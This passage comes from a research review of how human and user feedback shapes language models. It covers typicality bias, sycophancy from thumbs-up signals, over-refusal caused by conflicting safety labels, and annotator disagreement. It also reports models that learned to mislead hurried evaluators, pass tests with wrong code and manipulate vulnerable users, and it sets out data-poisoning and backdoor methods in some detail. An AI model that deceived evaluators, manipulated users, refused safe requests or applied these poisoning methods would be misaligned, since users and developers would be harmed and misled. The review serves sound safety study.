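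According to the evaluators' comments, the question-answering models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to make consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. Its programs could pass all of an evaluator's tests and still be wrong.

Because of the time limits, these results apply more to hurried annotation than to careful expert review. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too much to read properly in three minutes. The programming reward was also only an approximation of human judgment. The researchers noticed that people usually tried a couple of simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest ones. These scores agreed with people's judgments almost as well as people agreed with each other.

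Even so, the researchers had not tried to make the models misleading. They used ordinary rewards based on what people could check, so the models weren't penalized for other errors. Retraining on new labels might not fix this, because hurried annotators would find errors harder to spot in the new model's answers than in the old one's.

### Familiar phrasing

Annotators may also prefer answers that sound familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that annotators tend to favour answers to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Because of this tendency, known as typicality bias, even a reward model that captured annotators' preferences perfectly would favour conventional answers.

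The formula for RLHF shows how this reduces variety. Suppose the reward includes a bonus of a·log π₀(y | x), where a measures the strength of the taste for familiar answers. Training then changes the probabilities as follows, if the answers are otherwise equally good:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + k·a)

A starting model might call the heroine of a story Elara 30% of the time and use seven other names 10% of the time each. With a = 0.5, an answer that is three times as probable as the alternative wins 63% of comparisons. At k = 4, training raises each probability to the third power before rescaling, so the model calls the heroine Elara in 79% of stories. This can happen even if annotators don't particularly like the name, as long as they find the most common choice slightly more natural each time.

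Some evidence does suggest that preference training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu, who found that DPO reduced variety while supervised tuning preserved it. After training, 40% to 79% of the questions in a test of common misconceptions each got answers that all had the same meaning. That may be desirable for a factual question with one right answer, but it is a clearer loss in fiction or brainstorming.

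The loss of variety could also have causes other than annotators' taste. The same paper cites a study by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that answers can be less or more varied than the human writing they are compared with, depending on the model and the dataset.

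### Training on users' approval

Users have more reason than hired annotators to reward agreement because their own beliefs and feelings are at stake. The best-known example of the flattery this can produce is a GPT-4o update for which OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward. OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025.

This can happen abruptly. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the main reward scores a correction 0.4 higher than agreement, and the starting model gives each half the time. At k = 5, the trained model agrees with a mistaken user 12% of the time. Adding a signal from users' clicks that scores agreement 0.6 higher puts agreement ahead by 0.2 overall, and the trained model then agrees 73% of the time.

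Only the total matters in this calculation, so weakening the main reward has the same effect as giving the clicks more weight. This makes it hard to say how much the clicks contributed to the GPT-4o update. OpenAI changed several things at once, and its explanation is a judgment about one incident, not the result of a controlled test.

In *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained models to win positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme sycophancy, deception and manipulation, and directed these at the users most vulnerable to them.

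The covariance result helps explain the targeting because it applies to each prompt separately. If a message shows that its writer will reward flattery, flattery will become more common in answers to similar messages, even if other users dislike it. An average over all users can hide this almost completely. If vulnerable users make up 2% of all users, a model that manipulates 90% of them and nobody else would have an overall manipulation rate of only 1.8%.

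Williams and colleagues also tried letting annotators veto users' feedback. This reduced or removed the harmful behaviour in some settings but made things worse in others, because the models learned forms of manipulation that were harder to detect.

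## What does a model learn from judgments that contradict each other?

Annotators who share a taste bias a model toward it, but careful annotators can also disagree with each other, either because the developer told them to apply different standards or because they want different things. In both cases, an ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, and you can't tell from that score that the labels behind it conflicted.

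### Conflicting instructions

If someone asks a model how to open a locked car without the key, an annotator told to reward helpfulness will prefer clear instructions, while one told to prevent harm may prefer a refusal. Their labels contradict each other, although neither annotator has made a mistake.

OpenAI used both standards for InstructGPT, putting helpfulness first in training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues explain that putting safety first in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and it might then have refused innocent ones too. So the model mostly learned to comply from the training labels. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3, but when told to be toxic, its answers were much more toxic than GPT-3's. Under their instructions, the final graders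 would count those toxic answers as failures, even though the model was doing what the user asked.

Anthropic's 2022 dataset combined both standards. In ordinary conversations, annotators chose the more helpful answer. In conversations where they were trying to provoke the model, they chose the more harmful answer, so that training could steer the model away from it. Bai and colleagues report that reward models trained on only one kind of label did far worse than chance on the other, usually giving the higher score to the answer labelled as worse.

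Training on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels worked better, especially for large models. Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model may learn to classify the request first and then apply the standard for that type of request. When they gave harmlessness labels ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for their smallest model and by only 1.5% for their largest.

This solution depends on the reward model identifying which standard applies. Suppose it can't distinguish innocent questions about household chemicals from harmful ones. An answer beats a refusal in 90% of the helpfulness labels and loses to it in 90% of the harmlessness labels. If 60% of the labels for similar questions are harmlessness labels, the refusal wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of comparisons and scores 0.32 higher than the answer. A model that starts out refusing half the time will then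 refuse 78% of the time at k = 4. If 60% were helpfulness labels instead, it would refuse 22% of the time.

### How evasive answers arise

Anthropic's early models became evasive. Many gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. A model can probably get a very good harmlessness score just by recognising harmful requests and replying "I can't answer that", which is much easier to learn than being helpful.

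Anthropic's labeling method made this worse. Because annotators picked the more harmful answer, their labels showed the model what to avoid but not how to respond excellently to a harmful request, for example by explaining the problem with it and trying to talk the user out of it. Anthropic partly solved this by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) give a blunter explanation in *Constitutional AI*, that annotators rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. For the paper's evaluation, Anthropic told annotators to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. *Constitutional AI* says this instruction is why the model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels did not have a larger lead in harmlessness over the one trained on helpfulness labels alone. Annotators had therefore been counting some evasiveness as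 harmlessness.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI later measured the side effects of safety labels more directly in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). Their annotators had labelled similar prompts for months and had detailed scoring rules, but the first model trained on their labels refused every safe request in the test set. The researchers traced this to the data, which had too few comparisons that ranked refusing a safe request low. Missing comparisons can therefore make a model evasive even without contradictory labels.

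The model trained on the repaired data gave no unsafe answers in a human evaluation, compared with about 6% for a model trained only for helpfulness. But it answered only 84.7% of safe requests, down from 98.1%. The safety labels made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data.

The combined standard can also fail in the other direction. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness labels, its harmlessness labels or both, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

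| Training labels | Scored the harmful answer to a jailbreak higher | Picked the more helpful answer to an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model preferred the harmful answer a quarter of the time, apparently because a detailed harmful answer can gain more from looking helpful than it loses from being harmful. (The harmlessness-only model was at chance on helpfulness, not below it as in Bai and colleagues' experiment, so the size of the conflict may depend on the model or the test.)

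A reward model trained on contradictory labels also ranks some of its training pairs in the opposite order to their labels. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a small open reward model trained on Anthropic's dataset, among others. The model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the dataset's pairs, including 8% where an earlier version, not yet trained on this dataset, had matched the label. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where both versions matched it, but on only 34% of those where neither did. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to ambiguous entries. The reward model seems to have learned the dominant pattern and applied it even to many pairs whose labels did not fit it, whether or not those labels were mistakes.

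Vague instructions create another kind of conflict, because annotators have to fill the gaps themselves. In one OpenAI experiment, some annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number. Mu and colleagues point out that this would not have helped users in other regions.

### Why careful people disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) studied disagreement in two datasets that kept each annotator's judgment. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four annotators, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five. The study counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

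They then sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes. The percentages are shares of the diverging pairs they examined and add up to more than 100% because one pair can have several causes.

| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes itself and the other starts acting like one | 20% | 22% |
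| Response style | Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | A numbered list or headings for comparing two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | Schrödinger's cat explained with more or less physics | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether to list "acceptable" ways to hit a pet or reject the idea | 16% | 0% |
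| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and invented content | A wrong method for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of the disagreements involve matters such as length, complexity or an underspecified request. Length was the most common cause in both datasets. Annotators may favor long answers on average, but many of them would have preferred a shorter one.

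These percentages are approximate because three of the researchers assigned causes to 50 pairs from each dataset and agreed with each other only moderately. Real errors still contributed to between a seventh and a quarter of the disagreements. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why disagreements about safety and refusal style appear there and not in HelpSteer2.

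### What one score does with disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input. In Anthropic's combined dataset, the hidden context is whether the annotator was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. When annotators disagree with each other, it is which of them gave the label. The researchers proved that, with unlimited labels and equally frequent comparisons of every pair, the reward model combines the labels by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each answer by its average chance of beating the others.

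Suppose a prompt has three answers, and 55% of annotators rank A over B over C, while the other 45% rank B over C over A.

| Answer | Win rates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 against B, 0.55 against C | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 against A, 1.00 against C | 0.725 |
| C | 0.45 against A, 0 against B | 0.225 |

The reward model ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to B. Fitting Bradley-Terry to these win rates gives B a reward 0.53 higher than A's, which implies that people would choose B over A 63% of the time, but they choose it only 45% of the time. If the starting model gives the three answers equally often, it will give B 89% of the time after training at k = 4.

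B is arguably a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 45% rank A last. But the outcome also depends on which other answers the annotators see. If the developer had left out C, A would have scored higher than B.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55% who favour A pretended to like C more than B, B's average would fall to 0.45, C's would rise to 0.50 and A would win with 0.55.

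Comparisons also leave out how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and learns from its mostly high-income users. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers the benefit by one point for 80% of users and raises it by twenty points for the other 20%. An answer that mentions it then raises the average benefit by 3.2 points but loses 80% of the comparisons. They prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited labels.

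Zhang and colleagues found that small gaps between an ordinary reward model's scores for two answers didn't reveal which pairs annotators strongly disagreed on. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, the models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Similar scores would be an imperfect signal of disagreement anyway, because they also fit two answers that everyone likes equally.

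Developers often reduce several labels to a majority vote before training, so a three-to-two split looks the same as a unanimous choice. Training on every annotator's label instead did not fix the problem in these tests.

AI judges were about as decisive when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. In MultiPref, one judge named a winner in 74% of diverging pairs and 73% of pairs with clear agreement. When annotators disagreed about whether the model should comply or refuse, the judge preferred the compliant answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. Feedback from a judge like this could make a model less cautious, whereas harmlessness labels made Anthropic's early models too cautious.

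### Whose preferences count

InstructGPT's annotators were a narrow group, mostly from the United States and Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 75% were under 35. More than 96% of the training data was in English. Anthropic recruited its Mechanical Turk workers in the United States.

OpenAI checked whether its reward model had merely learned the quirks of individual annotators. It divided the annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the held-out group, compared with 72.4% for annotators in the training groups. Individual quirks therefore made little difference, but all five groups came from the same pool, so the test could not detect a preference that the whole pool shared.

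*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) compares the opinions of nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with people's answers to US opinion surveys. Some of the models were base models, and others were tuned on human feedback. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, reviews this and similar research and concludes that language models consistently have social and political leanings.

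Yang extended the method to seven public reward models. Each model scored every possible answer to 493 survey questions. Yang converted the scores into percentages, as if they were the answers of a population, and measured how closely they matched the real answers of 60 groups of Americans. Yang also made a similar comparison on PRISM, using conversations with participants from different regions. In PRISM, the match with participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. How close the match was depended more on the reward model than on the group.

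The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar across models. The average correlation between two models' orderings of the US groups was 0.67. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but 0.30 for ethnic groups and 0.05 for citizens and non-citizens. The closest matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with more extreme political views tended to be matched less closely.

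That result is surprising if reward models simply copy their annotators, but part of it could come from the way Yang measured opinions. A reward model that scores every option about equally will appear to have evenly divided opinions, so it will look closest to the most divided group, whatever that group's members believe. This could also explain why different models ranked the groups in a similar order. The study shows that the models match some groups better than others, but it does not trace those differences to particular annotators.

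Mire and colleagues (2025), cited by Yang, found that reward models give lower scores to African American English. If annotators treat standard English as a sign of quality, the reward model will learn to give correct answers in other dialects lower scores because of their wording.

There is less evidence here about differences between countries. Yang cites Ryan and colleagues (2024), among others, for the concern that training toward a single "average" user can reduce the variety of views in a society. The US hotline number is a small but clear example of how this could happen, because a preference that suits people in one country becomes the standard for everyone.

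### Represent the disagreement or check it first?

Siththaranjan and colleagues kept disagreement in the reward by training reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A developer can then judge an answer by the low end of its range, which penalizes answers that do badly by either standard. For one such model, trained on Anthropic's combined labels, this method cut the rate of preferring harmful answers to jailbreak prompts from 32% to 13% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. These figures describe the reward model's choices, so they don't show whether a chatbot trained this way would become more evasive.

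Zhang and colleagues used similar models to detect disagreement. Their best versions scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, which is better than guessing but still unreliable. Ouyang and colleagues suggest training models that can adopt the preferences of different groups, and giving minority groups more weight when an answer particularly affects them. Prompting a reward model to take a group's perspective may not be enough, since Yang found no evidence that this overcame the models' existing biases.

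Ghafouri and colleagues would first check whether the labels express real preferences, because a model that represents several views may otherwise treat careless or arbitrary answers as points of view.

The two positions are compatible, and Zhang and colleagues' categories suggest where each applies. Some people want short answers, so a developer can let users choose the length. When a request is unclear, the model can ask what the user meant. An error needs correcting no matter how many annotators missed it. Disagreement about refusals is harder to resolve because a model can't both answer a request and refuse it, so someone has to set a policy.

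Filtering out annotators without settled preferences is meant to remove noise, but it can also change whose standards the model learns. In Ghafouri and colleagues' data, leaving out the highly inconsistent annotators changed some of the group's verdicts on what was harmful.

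## What can hostile users and annotators do to a model?

Some people knowingly give false feedback to damage a model, steer it or amuse themselves, whereas careful annotators who disagree still report what they prefer. One paid annotator claimed to have deliberately picked the worst answers, but giving false feedback is much easier with a chatbot that is open to the public.

### Helpers and trolls

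Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022, partly to learn from their feedback. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, asked how a developer could learn from honest users ("helpers") while ignoring hostile ones ("trolls").

The researchers simulated both groups so that they would know exactly which labels were false. They started with 30,000 messages from crowd workers, each correctly labelled "safe" or "unsafe". Half of the messages were deliberately hard to classify, such as offensive remarks without swear words. Each simulated user contributed about ten labelled messages. The researchers trained a small safety classifier (not a chatbot) on 200 messages and tested it on 1,000 others. The table shows its error rates when half of the users were trolls.

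| Kind of troll | Behaviour | No filter | Filter by message | Filter by user and message | All false labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Flips 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | Writes hard messages and flips 80% of labels | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy | Gives 80% of messages a random label | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe | Marks everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
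| Unsafe | Marks everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight | Writes only hard, unsafe messages and marks them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Safe and unsafe messages count equally in these figures, so guessing would give an error rate of 50%. With no trolls, the rate was 4%. Lazy trolls did less than half as much damage as ordinary ones because a random label is right half the time.

Both filters use the same check. A program divides the messages into several parts, trains a classifier on all but one, and compares the classifier's predictions for the remaining part with the users' labels. The message filter removes every label that differs from the prediction. The combined filter first removes all the labels of any user whose labels differ from the predictions too often, then removes the other users' labels that differ.

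A user's whole record is useful because a single disagreement could be the classifier's mistake. If the classifier is right 80% of the time, checking labels one at a time catches 80% of the false ones but also discards 20% of the true ones. Over ten labels, the classifier would disagree with a helper about twice and with an ordinary troll about seven times. Removing anyone with five or more disagreements would exclude 94% of the trolls and only 3% of the helpers.

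In the experiment, the combined filter found 83% of ordinary trolls' false labels, compared with 68% for the message filter, but nearly half of the labels the combined filter removed were correct. Removing suspicious users without checking anyone else's labels worked less well, with an error rate of 23%. Ju and colleagues consider this method too severe because it discards the correct labels that trolls sometimes give.

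No method that Ju and colleagues tried reduced the damage from gaslight trolls, and most made it worse. They suggest this is partly because the training data contained no correctly labelled messages of the same kind as the trolls'. The classifier doing the checking could therefore learn the trolls' labels and approve them. The message filter found only 12% of the false labels, and 71% of the labels it removed were true. But poor detection can't be the whole explanation, because the error rate rose to 38% even when removing suspicious users eliminated 63% of the gaslight trolls' labels and none of the helpers'. The paper does not explain this rise.

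The researchers also tested their approach on 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3. Considering a user's other messages identified bad messages better than judging each one alone. However, the test measured detection of rude or unhelpful messages, not false feedback.

### What happened after the public launch

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,000 conversations from BlenderBot 3's first months. They classed roughly 30% as adversarial, based on how many messages an automatic safety classifier had flagged. A small advertising trial before the launch had attracted far fewer hostile conversations, so publicity seems to have contributed.

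Crowd workers then judged samples of the chatbot's replies, which the researchers compared with users' reactions.

| User's reaction | Replies that crowd workers rated good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 90% |
| None | 83% |
| Thumbs-down, "other" reason | 71% |
| Thumbs-down, nonsensical | 53% |
| Thumbs-down, inappropriate | 46% |
| Thumbs-down, off topic | 38% |

Complaints that gave a specific reason were much more informative than a thumbs-up, which added little because most replies were good anyway. Complaints in adversarial conversations were about as reliable as those in ordinary ones, which suggests that people who insult a chatbot can still report honestly on the quality of its replies.

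A reward model trained on 94,000 of these reactions matched the crowd workers' unanimous verdicts 80.7% of the time. Filtering out unreliable users raised this to 82.0%, a much smaller gain than in the simulation, where half of the users were trolls. A reward model trained on only 23,000 judgments from crowd workers reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered reactions brought it to 89.2%. The test favours crowd workers' labels because it treats their verdicts as the truth.

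The researchers used a reward model trained on both kinds of feedback, plus existing safety datasets, to label the conversations and retrain the chatbot. They also dropped positive examples from users who had written unsafe messages. Crowd workers rated 94.4% of the new version's replies as good, up from 85.3%. This shows that a developer can learn from a public deployment with many hostile users. Clicks alone may not be enough, though, because in a test on a smaller model, Xu and colleagues found no significant gain from training directly on users' reactions.

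### Are ordinary reactions a usable signal?

Even users who mean no harm can teach a model bad habits. Liu and colleagues examined real conversations and found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Users tended to praise a model for not refusing an improper request, and some used praise to encourage it to go further. The simplest way of training on this feedback, which is to encourage praised answers and discourage criticised ones, had mixed results. For one model, it left scores on short questions unchanged and lowered scores on harder ones from 26 to 21.

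They also tested whether the content of a complaint helps a model improve its answer. GPT-4o mini rewrote answers that users had complained about, once using the complaint and once using only the original request. A reward model that was not given the complaint preferred the rewrite based on it only 19% of the time. When the reward model was given the complaint, it preferred that rewrite 48% of the time. Using the complaint therefore did not seem to improve the answers, even when the reward model took it into account.

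Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the judges rather than the feedback. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions. In one answer, it removed the condition from a database command so that the command would delete every user instead of only inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the faulty answers, with or without feedback explaining how to fix the error. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

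| Data | Model | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Even telling the models only that something was wrong helped, by 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one.

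Yet when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared Gemini 3 Flash's answers to the questions with planted errors, it preferred the answer written without feedback 38% of the time and the one written with feedback 27% of the time. When only the answer written with feedback had fixed the error, the judge picked it 55% of the time. On real complaints, this fell to 34%. The judge had particular trouble with errors that a model could not fix without help, and it seemed to favour stylistic polish over corrections. If so, studies that rely on AI judges will undervalue feedback that gives a model new information.

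The evidence is strongest for the planted errors, where the feedback was designed to be correct. For real complaints, an AI judge counted a problem as fixed if the new answer did what the user had asked, so a model that gave in to a mistaken user or a troll could count as a success. The judge's decisions also agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). The comparison judge did not see the complaint, so it may sometimes have been unable to tell what the user needed.

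Don-Yehiya and colleagues had also set aside more than half of the real complaints because a model judged that they did not apply to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a preference, not correcting an error. The two papers are therefore compatible. Raw reactions are noisy, but specific corrections can be very useful once a developer separates them from personal preferences. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their result to carry over to training, but tested only whether models could revise individual answers.

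### Poisoned instruction examples

Someone who plans an attack can choose examples to produce a particular effect, whereas a troll may lie at random. Many such planned attacks create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain feature, known as a trigger. The trigger can be an ordinary name or a style of writing. Routine tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor because the model behaves normally the rest of the time.

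Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, tried to make models treat any text that mentioned a chosen name as positive. They trained the models on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, with up to 400 poisoned examples spread across five of them. They then tested the models on 13 tasks that were not in the training data, such as detecting hate speech. With 100 poisoned examples, a three-billion-parameter model classed 93% of negative texts containing the name as positive, and its accuracy on other texts was unaffected.

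The attack worked even when the researchers used only positive texts with accurate labels. With 100 of these examples the error rate was 56%, and with 400 it rose to 78%. An annotator checking the examples one at a time would find nothing wrong, whereas a careful reader could often spot the accidental faults in Alpaca's data.

In a more ambitious test, the researchers poisoned some of 756 training tasks to make models fail at almost anything involving the name. The poisoned models' scores on new tasks fell by an average of 39 points across the settings tested, and the models often replied with a single character. Larger models were easier to poison in the first experiment but somewhat more resistant in this one.

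Wan and colleagues tried two defences against the first attack:

- **Filtering.** After two passes through the data, they removed the 6.3% of examples that the model found hardest to predict. This caught half of the poisoned examples. Retraining on the rest reduced the error rate from 93% to 35% and cost 3 points of ordinary accuracy.
- **Stopping early.** Training for two passes instead of ten reduced the error rate to 21%, at a cost of 4.5 points of accuracy. The model learned the poisoned pattern more slowly than the legitimate tasks.

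How well filtering works depends heavily on when it is done. After six training passes, the model had learned the poisoned examples so well that catching half of them would have meant discarding 53% of the data. A developer who doesn't know whether an attack has happened must also decide whether to discard data as a precaution.

In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) used a dialect as the trigger. They paired prompts in African American Vernacular English with toxic answers based on racial stereotypes, and mixed these pairs into ordinary instruction examples. They then tuned Llama models with one and three billion parameters on datasets containing from 0.1% to 5% poisoned data. At 1%, or about 40 poisoned examples among 4,000 clean ones, the smaller model's answers to prompts in the dialect were already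 markedly more toxic. Answers to the same prompts in standard English changed comparatively little.

The effect was stronger in the larger model, although two models are too few to establish a trend. According to GPT-4o, which was used as a judge, the answers to prompts in the dialect also portrayed people as aggressive, criminal or unintelligent. A safety test written only in standard English could miss this bias almost entirely. The paper calls for tests that cover dialects and for targeted ways of removing such bias.

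### Poisoned preference labels

Annotators who compare answers usually can't change the prompt or write a new answer, but they can report a false preference. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether false preferences alone could make a model wordier. They took a public dataset of about 330,000 comparisons, in which annotators had picked the less harmful of two answers, and reversed 5% of the labels to favour the longer answer. After RLHF, the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, and 73% of answers were longer than those of a model trained on the original labels.

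The attack worked best when the researchers chose pairs with a large difference in length and little difference in safety. This selection also made the attack less conspicuous, because the share of harmful answers rose only from 7.4% to 9.9%. When they instead picked at random among pairs where the shorter answer had won, the average answer was 74 tokens long and the share of harmful answers rose to 13.7%. With the same method, reversing 5% of labels to favour exclamation marks raised their measured frequency in answers from 1.7% to 76%.

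As a defence, Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of training pairs that were hardest for the reward model to fit. Answers were still 77 tokens long on average, and the share of harmful answers rose to 12%. The filter probably removed some valid but difficult safety labels along with the false ones.

*PoisonBench* (Fu and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of attacks on preference data. As Abbas and colleagues summarise it, some attacks insert particular content into answers, such as a brand or a politician's name, and others make a model less helpful or more toxic when a trigger is present. Even small amounts of poisoned data had an effect, which was log-linearly related to the poisoned share of the data. The models also often responded to variations on the trigger that had never appeared in training, so searching for one fixed word would not reliably expose a backdoor.

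How few labels would an attacker need to change? Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, approach this mathematically. In the simplest case they consider, the reward model describes each answer by a fixed list of features and gives it a score that is a weighted sum of them. The fitted weights, r, then satisfy:

Σ θᵢ dᵢ = Σ σ(r · dᵢ) dᵢ

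Here dᵢ is the difference in features between the two answers in pair i, θᵢ is the probability that annotators prefer the first answer, and Σ sums over all pairs. Labels appear only on the left side, so any two sets of labels that give the same sum there produce the same reward model.

This gives an attacker a choice of which labels to change. If length is the only feature, reversing one label on a pair whose answers differ by 300 words has the same effect as reversing 30 labels on pairs that differ by 10 words. With several features, the attacker has to match a total for each one, which is easier when there are far more pairs than features. Kusaka and colleagues show that finding the smallest set of label changes is a standard optimization problem, and that solving it can reduce the number of changes an existing attack needs without weakening it.

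The minimum number of labels an attacker must change depends on the dataset and the attacker's goal. The proofs by Kusaka and colleagues assume that the attacker can see all the data and change labels by fractions, as if many people had labelled each pair. Still, developers can use their work to estimate how far a given number of untrusted labels could move a reward model. Simply counting suspicious labels could badly underestimate the risk.

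Users may not need access to the dataset. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a single user who could only write prompts and vote on the replies changed what a model later told everyone else. All users share the same model, so training on one person's votes can affect the answers others get. Ordinary voters offer little protection on subjects that hardly anyone else asks about.

### Does the number or the share matter?

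Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that more clean data does not necessarily dilute an attack. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make it produce gibberish after a trigger.

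The attack worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents.

This main result concerns pretraining, where the poison comes from web documents and not from human feedback. Producing gibberish is also a malfunction rather than a bias. In smaller tuning experiments, the researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. For the Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. These experiments do not show that 250 examples are enough for every kind of tuning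 or every target behaviour.

One plausible explanation is that clean examples rarely contain the trigger, so they rarely contradict what the model learns from the poisoned ones. An attacker who wants longer answers to every question, however, has to compete with all the honest labels that favour short ones, so the share of poisoned labels should matter more. Wang and colleagues lengthened answers by about a third by reversing 5% of their labels, or about 16,500 comparisons. Collecting more honest feedback should therefore dilute an attack on a model's general behaviour more than one aimed at a rare name or topic.

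Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues taught another model to switch from English to German after a trigger, the effect slowly faded as they continued pretraining on clean text. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic instruction and safety tuning, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

### Could this happen to a real product?

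Some laboratory assumptions are more realistic than they look. The attacker in *RLHFPoison* controls 5% of the labels. About 20 workers supplied most of Anthropic's early preference data, at an average of 4% each, so two of them working together could have exceeded that share. Wan and colleagues' strongest attacks relied on ten passes through the instruction data, and OpenAI made sixteen for InstructGPT. Web documents are exposed too. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

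Other assumptions give the attacker unrealistic advantages. *RLHFPoison* lets the attacker search the whole dataset for the most useful comparisons, while a real annotator can change only the labels for the pairs they receive. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the carefully chosen labels no longer had a clear advantage over the randomly chosen ones. Most of the models in these studies were also small, and the experiments usually tested only one stage of training. A commercial developer may add several more stages, remove suspicious accounts and combine user feedback with other rewards. These steps could weaken an attack, but the studies don't measure by how much.

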